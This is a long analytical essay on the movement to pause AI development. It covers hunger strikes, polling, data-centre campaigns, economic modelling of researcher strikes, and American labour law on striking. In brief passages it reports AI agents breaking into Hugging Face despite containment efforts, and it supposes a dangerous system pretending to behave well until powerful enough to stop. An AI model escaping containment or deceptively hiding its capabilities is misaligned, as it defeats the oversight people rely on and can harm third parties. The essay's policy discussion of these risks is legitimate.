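A few activists have tried to make up for small numbers with greater commitment. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and asked the company's managers and staff to stop the race to general intelligence. Trazzi then held a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He told Transformer, for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that he had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought it was too easy for a company to ignore. Both strikes got a fair amount of press coverage, but Morgan writes that neither company responded.

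On 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, 22-year-old Elliot Callender started another hunger strike at the same headquarters. He wanted Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) lists some of his other demands, including that the company spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty and put a message headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. He had eight conditions and would end the strike if Anthropic met any one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Callender also said he would stop if his health fell below limits he had set.

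He told reporters that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go beyond 40 days, and that he planned to move on to OpenAI afterwards (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). A second person joined him on the second day. He was still there on 2 December, his tenth day without food, when Pho (2026) pointed out in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that many people in AI safety talk about an apocalypse but are reluctant to take drastic measures.

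Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Barrientos notes in *Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic Hits Day Three* that the company has told the news agency AFP it has not reached the stage of recursive self-improvement. This loosely answers the protesters, but Anthropic had also disclosed in November, before selling its shares, that its technology had passed a threshold that required precautions against self-improvement. Both statements could be true if the threshold comes before the stage of recursive self-improvement.

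A hunger strike works by embarrassing a company, since it doesn't deprive the company of anything it needs. Bad publicity is a weak threat to a business whose chief executive already warns the public about AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has probably come closer than any other company head to granting a protest demand. In January 2026 he was asked about a collective pause and answered "I think so". The marches are unlikely to have prompted his answer, since all the large ones came later.

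### What the polls measure

Public opinion is far more favourable to the movement than the size of its protests suggests. Nearly eight in ten Americans want to slow or stop AI development, according to a national poll that Mowshowitz cites. The pollster David Shor, whom he also quotes, found in autumn 2026 that 64% of American voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that 80% expected widespread job losses within five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted the government to act immediately, even after the pollsters reminded them of the risk from China.

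British opinion looked similar well before the events of 2026. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans and 74% thought it crucial to keep AI from exceeding human abilities. ControlAI wants a ban and paid for the poll, so the choice of questions may have raised these figures.

AI was still not a top issue for voters. In January, Shor's company, Blue Rose Research (2026), ranked it 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. By autumn it was 22nd, about level with crime. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion, though those three had fallen low in the ranking.

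The Argument, an American magazine, found the same gap in its poll. A quarter of voters thought AI could cause human extinction but did not rank AI as an important issue. Only 6% put it among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. If so, events may do more than better arguments from campaigners to make AI a priority for voters.

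Salience can change quickly, however. Shor said it rose as much in one week of autumn 2026 as in the whole previous year. Mowshowitz thought this would hurt the Republicans in the November midterm elections. The result can't show whether he was right, because the president's party nearly always loses seats in a midterm. The 2028 presidential race may be a better test. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a survey in which 81% of American voters called it essential or important for the candidates to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs. More than half of those surveyed used an AI tool every week, so they may well want rules for AI without wanting less of it.

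### Legislators and data centres

American legislators have become much more eager to talk about the dangers of AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used to struggle for their attention. In the autumn he went to Washington to see one member of Congress, and about six others came in during the meeting to ask how much time was left and what they should do. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents, one senator asked whether Congress should ban recursive self-improvement, according to an observer whom Mowshowitz quotes. The senators there wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers, though some worried about falling behind China. Congress is still a long way from passing a ban, but the nuclear freeze also began there as an issue on which members felt they needed a position.

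At the February march, PauseAI complained that British ministers had promised to make AI safety a priority but hadn't even opened a consultation. In September, more than 70 parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Burnham later called for urgent regulation, after an attack using AI hit the government department that pays pensions and benefits. In October the House of Commons Library, which does research for members of parliament, noted that Britain still had no specific law on AI.

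Campaigns against data centres are the only part of the movement that could deny the companies physical infrastructure. Global Action Plan, an environmental group, coordinated several demonstrations against data centres around Britain on the weekend of the February march. Opponents of particular sites travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff to march with Pull the Plug in December and call for a halt to all new data centres, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026).

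Blocking a data centre locally would slow frontier AI only if the company would have used it to develop frontier models and could not easily build a replacement in another county or country. Sites with enough electricity may be scarce, which would make each refusal more effective. But many people who object to a data centre are worried about its use of water, power or land, and a developer can win them over by solving those problems without slowing its model training. A national moratorium would be harder to avoid than a local one, though companies could still build abroad.

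### Accidents or unemployment

A ban on advanced AI would need public support that lasts for years, and philosophers disagree about what could produce it. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that people are unlikely to support a ban until they have seen AI do serious harm. Technical safety work prevents small accidents, so it may keep the public complacent until a disaster too big to recover from. In that case, making each system safer could make extinction more likely. They suggest that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

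Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, agree that a ban may be necessary but object to making serious accidents more likely in order to get one. They doubt that this is permissible when the ban might never come, or might turn out not to have been needed. The accident would also have to be the right size. If it killed a few people, companies could call it a glitch and promise to fix it, and if it were nearly fatal to humanity, a ban might come too late. There may also be no suitable accident, because a dangerous system might behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

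Sterri and Skjelbred propose building the movement on job losses instead. Mass unemployment is hard to dismiss as a glitch, and it affects people who would never join an AI safety group. They expect unions, which already have members, to coordinate across borders if workers everywhere face the same threat. Small businesses and employers' organisations might also join if they stand to lose heavily.

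The shock has to be sudden for this to work. If jobs disappear slowly, some workers will find new ones, governments will placate the rest with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred conclude that, in the short run, campaigners might have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income or taxes on the use of AI. They admit that this is ethically dubious, but think it is better than exploiting accidents, because most people already accept that a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives proper notice.

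Sterri and Skjelbred also see how it could go wrong. Sudden unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international cooperation harder, and it might leave more skilled and angry people willing to misuse AI. Workers would not trust a movement that had helped put them out of work, so the campaigners who sped up automation would have to keep their distance from those who organised the backlash. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether anyone could do that without being found out, though I find it hard to imagine.

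Another objection is that models might become dangerous before businesses have adopted AI widely enough to cause mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for more capable models only if current models make money, which they do by doing people's jobs. This answer seems weaker if AI can speed up its own development, because a company could then make large advances internally while other businesses are still reorganising to use AI.

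The events of 2026 give some support to the view that accidents can serve as useful warnings, but not to a policy of allowing them. OpenAI was trying to contain its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so the warning did not depend on anyone giving up safety work. The break-in alarmed senators and killed no one. But Mowshowitz places the tipping point at Coxon's resignation about two months later, which suggests that the public needed a person to explain what the accident meant.

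In Shor's figures, fear about jobs is even more widespread than fear of extinction, but it doesn't necessarily lead people to support a ban on research. A union can bargain over how its members' employers use AI, as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike, but such a deal doesn't restrict the training of new models. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves expect that a ban on using AI would be temporary and that research would continue while it was in force. Campaigners would still have to persuade workers who are angry about the threat to their jobs to demand limits on what companies build.

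### Drift and polarisation

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects a broad movement to take on everyone's complaints and drop extinction, the concern that brought the AI safety community into politics. He thinks causes that draw crowds, such as moratoriums on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks a badly run movement could lose AI safety's two assets, the credibility of its experts and a vague public preference for regulation. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, says the two sides can't even agree on the facts about some subjects, such as the water use of data centres.

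Alex McCoy, who organises the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever brings organised voters will shape the result. He doubts that talk of extinction could get hundreds of people to a protest. A 2025 Seismic poll partly supports him, since extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. But at the London marches in the autumn, PauseAI UK asked for a pause because of catastrophic risk and drew at least several hundred people, possibly twice as many as Pull the Plug attracted with a broader set of complaints and much better-known backers. Two marches don't prove much, but they show that the narrower message can draw hundreds of people.

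After Stop AI elected a new leader in 2025, it began to talk less about extinction and more about surveillance, autonomous weapons and jobs, partly because he thought very frightened people shut down. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of its organisers, told Morgan that for her the cause was about being "anti-establishment" and "anti-fascist". People can hold those views and still want a ban on superintelligence, but a conservative who wants the same ban may not feel welcome.

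Support for slowing AI still crosses party lines in America. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US watched climate change become a partisan issue and wants to avoid a repeat "at all costs". His organisation accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. There are already some signs of a split. Mowshowitz noticed that Democrats were especially eager for meetings in the autumn, and Bernie Sanders is among the leaders of the popular backlash. But Josh Hawley, a very conservative Republican, was prominent at the Senate hearing.

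Da Rui and Fournes concede that a mass movement could drift, polarise or turn against AI in general, and they say they have planned PauseAI to prevent this. It campaigns on catastrophic risk and a pause, and it tries to make its protests look mainstream. They draw on the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who thought a lasting movement needs citizens, reformers, rebels and "change agents", who organise everyone else. PauseAI wants to be the change agent and leave rebellion to other groups, because Da Rui and Fournes fear that voters would otherwise confuse it with the opponents of data centres, whom parts of the industry are trying to portray as saboteurs or foreign agents.

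This is a sensible plan, but nobody has tried it on a large movement. PauseAI can choose its own placards and speakers, but it can't train tens of thousands of new supporters in a week or stop journalists from lumping all marches against AI together. Its best protection may be the demand in its name, because people who join after losing their jobs and people who join because they fear extinction all ask their representatives for a pause.

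## How much a strike by AI researchers would slow progress

A strike by AI researchers would slow frontier AI directly, without anyone having to win over voters or legislators first. Staff could stop work altogether or hold a research strike, staying employed but refusing to do work that makes models more capable. The time gained would depend on how much research a company could still do with its remaining staff, chips and AI agents.

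### Compute and labour

Economists have a standard formula for production in which one input can partly replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI research. In a simplified form, it is:

Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is the pace of research, *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour. All three equal 1 before the strike. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute, and 1 − *a* is the importance of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a company can use compute to make up for missing researchers, or the other way round. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, extra chips are of little use without people to plan the experiments and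 interpret the results.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and half the researchers strike, so *L* falls to 0.5 while *K* stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and the pace is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/0.5), or 67% of normal. If σ is 2, then *r* is 0.5 and the pace is (0.5 + 0.5 × √0.5)², or 73% of normal. Over a three-month strike, the lost progress would be about 1 month in the first case and 0.8 months in the second.

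| Labour withdrawn | Pace left if σ = 0.5 | Months lost | Pace left if σ = 2 | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.3 | 90% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.0 | 73% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 18% | 2.5 | 43% | 1.7 |

Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple but probably exaggerate the importance of people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With that weight, a three-month strike by half the staff would delay progress by about three weeks if σ is 0.5, and by two and a half weeks if σ is 2.

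A survey at OpenAI suggests a slightly higher weight for labour. The company asked research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. OpenAI reported in November that the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If those two losses would be equally harmful, labour's weight in the formula is about 0.4 for any σ between 0.5 and 2. However, the questions were hypothetical, and staff did not have to give anything up.

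Duplicated work would make a strike less effective. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams may make the same discovery, in which case the second copy is mostly worthless. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising research effort to a power of at most 1. If that power were 0.5, cutting effort to 67% of its previous level would slow progress only to 82% of its previous rate.

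All these figures describe progress in algorithms, which is only one reason models improve. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two thirds each year. The compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, algorithms account for roughly two fifths of the combined growth. A company that already had a working method and enough chips could keep training larger models during a strike, as long as it still had people who could run the training.

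### Estimates of the elasticity

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the companies used more of it per employee. From the strength of that response, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are good substitutes. If compute and researchers are weighted equally, a company that lost 90% of its researchers would still work at 46% of its normal pace.

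But an experiment on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input alongside researchers is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, neither input can replace the other at all, so losing half the researchers would halve the pace of progress, and losing 90% would cut it by 90%.

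Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right, and their data are poor. The headcounts include operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. They also had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would not change σ if it were the same factor every year. But if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it treats the number of large experiments as practically constant.

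There seems to be no better estimate yet. In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors, who include both Whitfill and Wu, described the 2025 findings as "inconclusive" and listed nothing newer. They would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, but factories are only loosely comparable to AI labs.

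The disagreement over σ matters less than it first appears for a strike by half the staff. With equal weights, raising σ from 0 to 2.58 lowers the progress lost in a three-month strike from 1.5 months to 0.8. If 90% walked out, the same change in σ would lower the loss from 2.7 months to 1.6. In both cases, a short strike delays progress by less time than it lasts, so campaigners who want a delay of years would need a very long strike or one that wins a lasting concession.

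### Scarce researchers and their replacements

The formula treats every researcher as equally productive, which the companies clearly don't believe. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are in extremely short supply and that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars last year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks a company would want to negotiate if just a dozen of its top researchers threatened to walk out. He thinks their scarcity protects them from being fired better than labour law does.

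If a tenth of a company's researchers did half of the effective work, a strike by that tenth would slow progress to 67–73% of its normal pace, the same as losing half the researchers if all were equally skilled. A strike by half of the other researchers would involve more than four times as many people, but the company would still work at 86–87% of its normal pace. Nobody outside the companies knows how concentrated the work is. Pay is an imperfect guide, because a company may offer someone very high pay partly to keep them away from a rival.

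Companies could replace the rest of their workforce more easily. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a company's normal recruitment adds 19–32% of its original workforce in three months. A company that lost half its staff could therefore recover to 69–82% of its original size by the end of a three-month strike, if it could still attract applicants. Newcomers would take time to learn the company's code and methods, and some candidates would refuse to replace strikers.

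Managers and non-strikers could also keep the most valuable projects going. They would probably continue a large training run that had already begun and postpone more speculative research. A strike might therefore have little visible effect in its first weeks and delay the next generation of models more than the current one.

The effect of a strike also depends on which staff are willing to join it. The people most worried about AI often work on safety. If they were the main group to leave, the company would lose its checks on new models while most of its capability research continued. A research strike avoids this problem because safety staff can keep working while their colleagues refuse to make models more capable. Some of those colleagues could move to safety work until the strike ends.

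### One company or all of them

A strike at one company can delay that company's models more than it delays the frontier. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of the second developer, and a strike stops the leader's research for three months. The second developer reaches the leader's old position after one month and then moves beyond it. When the strike ends, the frontier is one month behind where it would have been, and the company whose staff went on strike is two months behind the second developer.

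More generally, a strike delays the frontier by the months it sets the leader back or the months the leader is ahead of its nearest rival that keeps working, whichever is smaller. The delay could be shorter if the rival hires the strikers, or longer if the rival depends on copying the leader's published models, since it would have less to copy.

A general strike, in which staff at all the leading AI companies stopped work at once, would remove the nearest rivals from this calculation. Executives would also find it easier to accept, because none of them would fall behind the others. Alexander describes a more limited form of coordination. If OpenAI's managers told researchers to build a type of model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, the researchers could refuse. If the managers replied that Anthropic would build it first, the researchers could ask Anthropic's staff to refuse too.

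Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build such a model. A general strike has the same weakness if it covers only the leading American companies. If a Chinese developer were three months behind and kept up its pace, the strike could delay the frontier by at most three months, however long it lasted. Developers elsewhere could also keep improving open models, whose parameters anyone can download, without the strikers' help. Alexander hopes that an agreement between the staff of two companies could be a starting point for government action or an international deal, which might reach developers whose staff never joined.

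### When AI agents supply the labour

So far, *L* has meant people. If AI agents can do the same work, the company has more labour in total and the strikers supply a smaller part of it. Suppose agents supply 60% of effective research labour and humans supply 40%. A walkout by half the humans then removes only 20% of the total. With equal weights for compute and labour, the company keeps 89% of its pace if σ is 0.5 and 90% if it is 2, so a three-month strike delays it by about ten days. Before the company had agents, a three-month walkout by half its human researchers would have delayed it by about a month.

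The assumption of 60% is plausible. If AI makes researchers *u* times as productive, it accounts for 1 − 1/*u* of what they and the AI produce together, so 60% means that AI makes them 2.5 times as productive. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that researchers were more than twice as productive under standard economic assumptions, though some of his colleagues disagree. The Decoder reported that the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees surveyed in March was a fourfold gain, which the company thought was somewhat too high. Infobae reported that by October staff were estimating gains of up to twelvefold in informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

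Counting hours gives an even larger share. In October, OpenAI ran 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Agents would make up about 85% of the workforce if an hour of their work were worth as much as an hour of a researcher's, but it is worth less, at least on harder tasks. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

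Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that in this 26%, Claude can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does at least large chunks of the work in more than 90% of the company's AI R&D, but none of the work that Anthropic measured is fully autonomous.

The ten-day estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the strikers' agents keep working without them. If each researcher's agents stopped when the researcher left, a walkout by half the researchers would remove half of all labour, human and AI. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Strikers would also stop choosing new tasks for the agents, although managers might have a long list ready.

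However, the remaining staff could probably direct many more agents than they do now. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. If the heaviest users can supervise that much work properly, a few non-strikers might take over the agents of many absent colleagues. The strikers' cancelled experiments would free up chips to run those agents. Managers under pressure might also accept less careful supervision, in which case the strike would make development more dangerous without slowing it much.

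In a small poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. This suggests that ordinary engineers have become easier to replace, but the researchers were choosing an assistant, and someone still has to decide what the assistant should do.

Faster progress offsets part of the strikers' lost leverage. If Anthropic now advances 1.9 times as fast as it did before October 2025, a ten-day delay holds back as much progress as a nineteen-day delay did then. This is still less than the one-month delay the same strike would have caused at a company without agents.

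### Whether researchers' power has peaked

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in May, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, that leading researchers are irreplaceable for now but are trying to automate their own work. If they succeed, they will lose their leverage before everyone else does. Alexander thinks AI could begin to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, so staff who want to organise should do so soon.

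The usual reply is that judgement will stay scarce after coding has become easy. The OpenAI researchers responsible for the first stage of training credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, they said they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Their colleagues in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

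*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, offers some experimental support for this. It describes giving agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them because of results from poor or synthetic data. They also left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

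Other evidence suggests that judgement may not stay scarce for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Researchers could keep some leverage even if only a small amount of the work still required humans. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. If the tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them, *s*, is below 1, then even with unlimited compute, research capacity cannot exceed *L*/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − *s*)), where *L* is human labour alone. If *s* is 0.5, the limit is 6.25 times what people could do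 without AI when AI can do 60% of the tasks, and 100 times when it can do 90%. In both cases, halving the number of people halves the limit.

The limit would make a strike powerful only if the company had so many agents that human tasks were slowing everything else down. OpenAI expects something like this, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of its researchers' time and becoming the main bottlenecks. But a limit of 100 times is so high that a company might run out of compute long before reaching it. Half the staff could then leave without slowing progress much, as long as the others could cover the remaining human tasks.

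Lovely is therefore probably right about researchers who mainly write code, because agents already do much of that work. People who choose research directions, or who can tell when an agent's result is wrong, may still be gaining leverage. A strike that depended on them would need far fewer participants than one by the whole workforce. But they are likely to be the hardest to recruit, because many run the projects the strike would stop and have the largest pay packages to lose.

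## What the law allows when staff strike over safety

Most employees of American AI companies can legally strike even though they have no union. Whether the company may fire them for striking depends on what the strike is about, how they carry it out and what jobs they hold.

### Walking out without a union

The right to strike comes from section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects "concerted activities" for collective bargaining "or other mutual aid or protection". Concerted activity means two or more employees acting together over their working conditions, and it doesn't require a vote or a contract.

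The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962). One January morning in 1959, the furnace at a Baltimore machine shop was broken and the temperature outside was 11°F (−12°C). Seven of the eight machinists on the shift went home, and the company fired them. The Court ruled that the law protected their walkout, even though they had made no specific demand, managers were already trying to fix the heating, and a company rule forbade leaving without permission. It added that workers can have a labour dispute even if their decision to walk out is unreasonable. AI researchers would therefore not have to prove that their fears were sound, only that the fears concerned their working conditions.

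The Act doesn't protect violence, illegal acts, strikes that break a contract or conduct that courts consider disloyal. The disloyalty rule comes from a 1953 case in which technicians at a television station, during a dispute with their employer, handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court let the station fire them. AI staff who publicly call their employer's product dangerous run a similar risk unless they connect the criticism to a dispute about their own work.

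In November 2026 Scott Alexander proposed that AI staff use section 7 to form organisations without seeking official recognition as unions. He thought two employees and a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would be enough. He is roughly right, since a company can't legally fire people for joining such a group or planning demands together. The group could press for outside evaluators or for figures on how the company divides its compute. But the company could refuse to negotiate, because the duty to bargain normally applies only to a union with majority support.

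### Whether AI safety is a workplace issue

In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what counts as "mutual aid or protection". A Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a newsletter that criticised, among other things, a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Court ruled for the employees, even though they already earned more than that wage. Section 7 covers appeals to legislators and support for the staff of other companies, so researchers at Anthropic could campaign together for a law or back strikers at OpenAI.

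The Court also said that some causes are too weakly connected to employees' interests as employees for the Act to protect, and it left the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, to decide where the limit lies. In a footnote, it suggested that workers have a weaker claim to use economic pressure over something their employer has no interest in or control over. Workers who strike to make the United States sign a treaty would therefore have a much weaker claim to protection than workers who hand out leaflets asking for one.

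Alexander accepts that a strike over fear of extinction would probably not count as a labour dispute, because a catastrophe that harms everyone isn't specifically a workplace problem. He argues that a strike over recursive self-improvement would count, since it would automate researchers' jobs. This is a good legal argument because the Act's definition of a labour dispute includes disputes about the "tenure" of employment, which automation would seriously threaten.

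A company could settle a dispute over jobs without slowing down, for example by guaranteeing everyone's job for five years while it continued to automate research. If the strikers refused because they wanted the research to stop, the Board might doubt that the strike had been about jobs. Alexander also suggests striking over safety team staffing and whistleblower protection, which are easier to connect to the workplace. But companies could grant both without delaying the training of their next model.

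### Why a research strike is risky

A research strike would let safety work continue, but it is probably the worst kind of strike to choose under American law. In *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, Landry (2016) explains that the National Labor Relations Board and the courts protect full strikes but not partial ones, in which employees do some of their work and refuse the rest.

The closest parallel is *Vencare Ancillary Services, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2003), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit about five therapists at a nursing home. They had no union, and most of them faced a pay cut. One morning in 1998 they refused to see patients until a senior manager met them, but stayed in the building and caught up on paperwork. They told their supervisor that they didn't expect to be paid. The company fired them for insubordination. The Board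 took the therapists' side. The judges sympathised with the five, who seemed to know nothing about labour law, but ruled that the company had acted lawfully because the therapists had kept doing part of their jobs. The law might have protected them if they had simply sat and waited.

Good intentions don't give strikers legal protection either. In 1995 teaching assistants at Yale withheld their students' grades but agreed to write recommendation letters, to limit the harm to students applying for jobs. According to Strom's *NFL Anthem Protests Highlight Another Flaw in Labor Law*, the Board counted the letters as evidence of a partial strike. Researchers who refused to train a more capable model but kept testing the current one for dangers would be in a similar position.

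Strom, a union lawyer, thinks the doctrine makes no sense. In 1954 the Board reasoned that a union running a partial strike was setting working conditions by itself, which an employer may not do. But that restriction applies only to employers that must bargain with a union. Where there is no union, managers can change conditions whenever they like, so it is hard to see why their staff can't. Strom also points out that an employer could simply reduce the pay of people who do only part of their work. These objections are strong but won't help a researcher until the Board or a court accepts them. *Partial Strikes and National Labor Policy* notes that Congress's definition of a strike includes a concerted slowdown, but an action can count as a strike without being protected by the Act.

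Staff could keep some of the benefits of a research strike by choosing which people strike instead of which tasks to refuse. Those who work on capabilities would stop all work, while safety staff would carry on with everything their managers assigned them. Each person would then clearly be either on strike or at work, so people who do both kinds of work would have to choose. The NLRB's *The Right to Strike* warns that a plan to strike, return and strike again isn't protected, so the strike would also have to be continuous.

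Strikers must also take reasonable precautions to protect the employer's property from imminent danger when they leave. Older cases involved an explosive boiler and a foundry about to pour molten iron. The modern equivalent might be a researcher who leaves hundreds of AI agents running unsupervised. After what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, strikers would be wise to shut their agents down safely or hand them over before walking out.

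### Replacements, supervisors and managers

Even a fully protected striker can lose her job to a replacement. In 1935 radio operators at Mackay Radio went on strike in San Francisco, and the company brought in staff from other cities. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1938 that the strikers were still employees and that the company couldn't punish them for union activity, but that it could hire replacements and keep them when the strike ended. This is still the rule for strikes over pay and conditions. But if the strikers are protesting against an illegal act by the employer, such as firing people for organising, the company has to give them their jobs back.

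Scarcity probably protects a company's top dozen researchers from this, as Alexander expects. But they may have little other protection, because the Act excludes supervisors. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or who can effectively recommend such decisions. Many leading researchers run teams, so they would count as supervisors. A researcher who directs only AI agents would not, because agents aren't employees.

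The courts also exclude managers, who make and carry out company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that Yeshiva University's professors were managers because they effectively ran its academic affairs. Someone who decides which kind of model a company builds next might be one too. So the people who could slow progress most by leaving are among the most likely to have no right to strike, and are protected instead by being hard to replace.

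The Act covers ordinary engineers, but they are easier to replace, especially as agents take over more of the coding. Andrias, in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, describes the penalties for illegally firing organisers as almost nonexistent. An employer usually owes only lost pay, minus what the worker has earned elsewhere since. This makes the remedy even weaker for workers in demand, because a researcher whom a rival hired within weeks on a similar salary would be owed almost nothing.

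The Board is now less friendly to employees. The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) reports that Republicans gained a 3–1 majority in August and intend to revisit decisions from the Biden years. In September the Board made it easier to discipline employees for misconduct during protected activity, as The National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026) explains. An engineer who loses his temper with a manager during a protest therefore has less legal protection than he did in the summer. The Board's General Counsel, Crystal Carey, decides which complaints to prosecute, and nobody can appeal if she declines. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), she told regional offices to apply existing law for now, but CDF Labor Law's *GC Carey Issues Much-Anticipated NLRB Guidance* (2026) lists protected concerted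 activity among the subjects on which she wants changes.

### Abnormally dangerous work

Section 502, a little-used part of the law, seems at first to fit a walkout over AI safety. Under it, employees who stop work in good faith "because of abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment are not legally on strike. A no-strike clause in their contract therefore doesn't bind them, and in the Board's view the employer can't permanently replace them.

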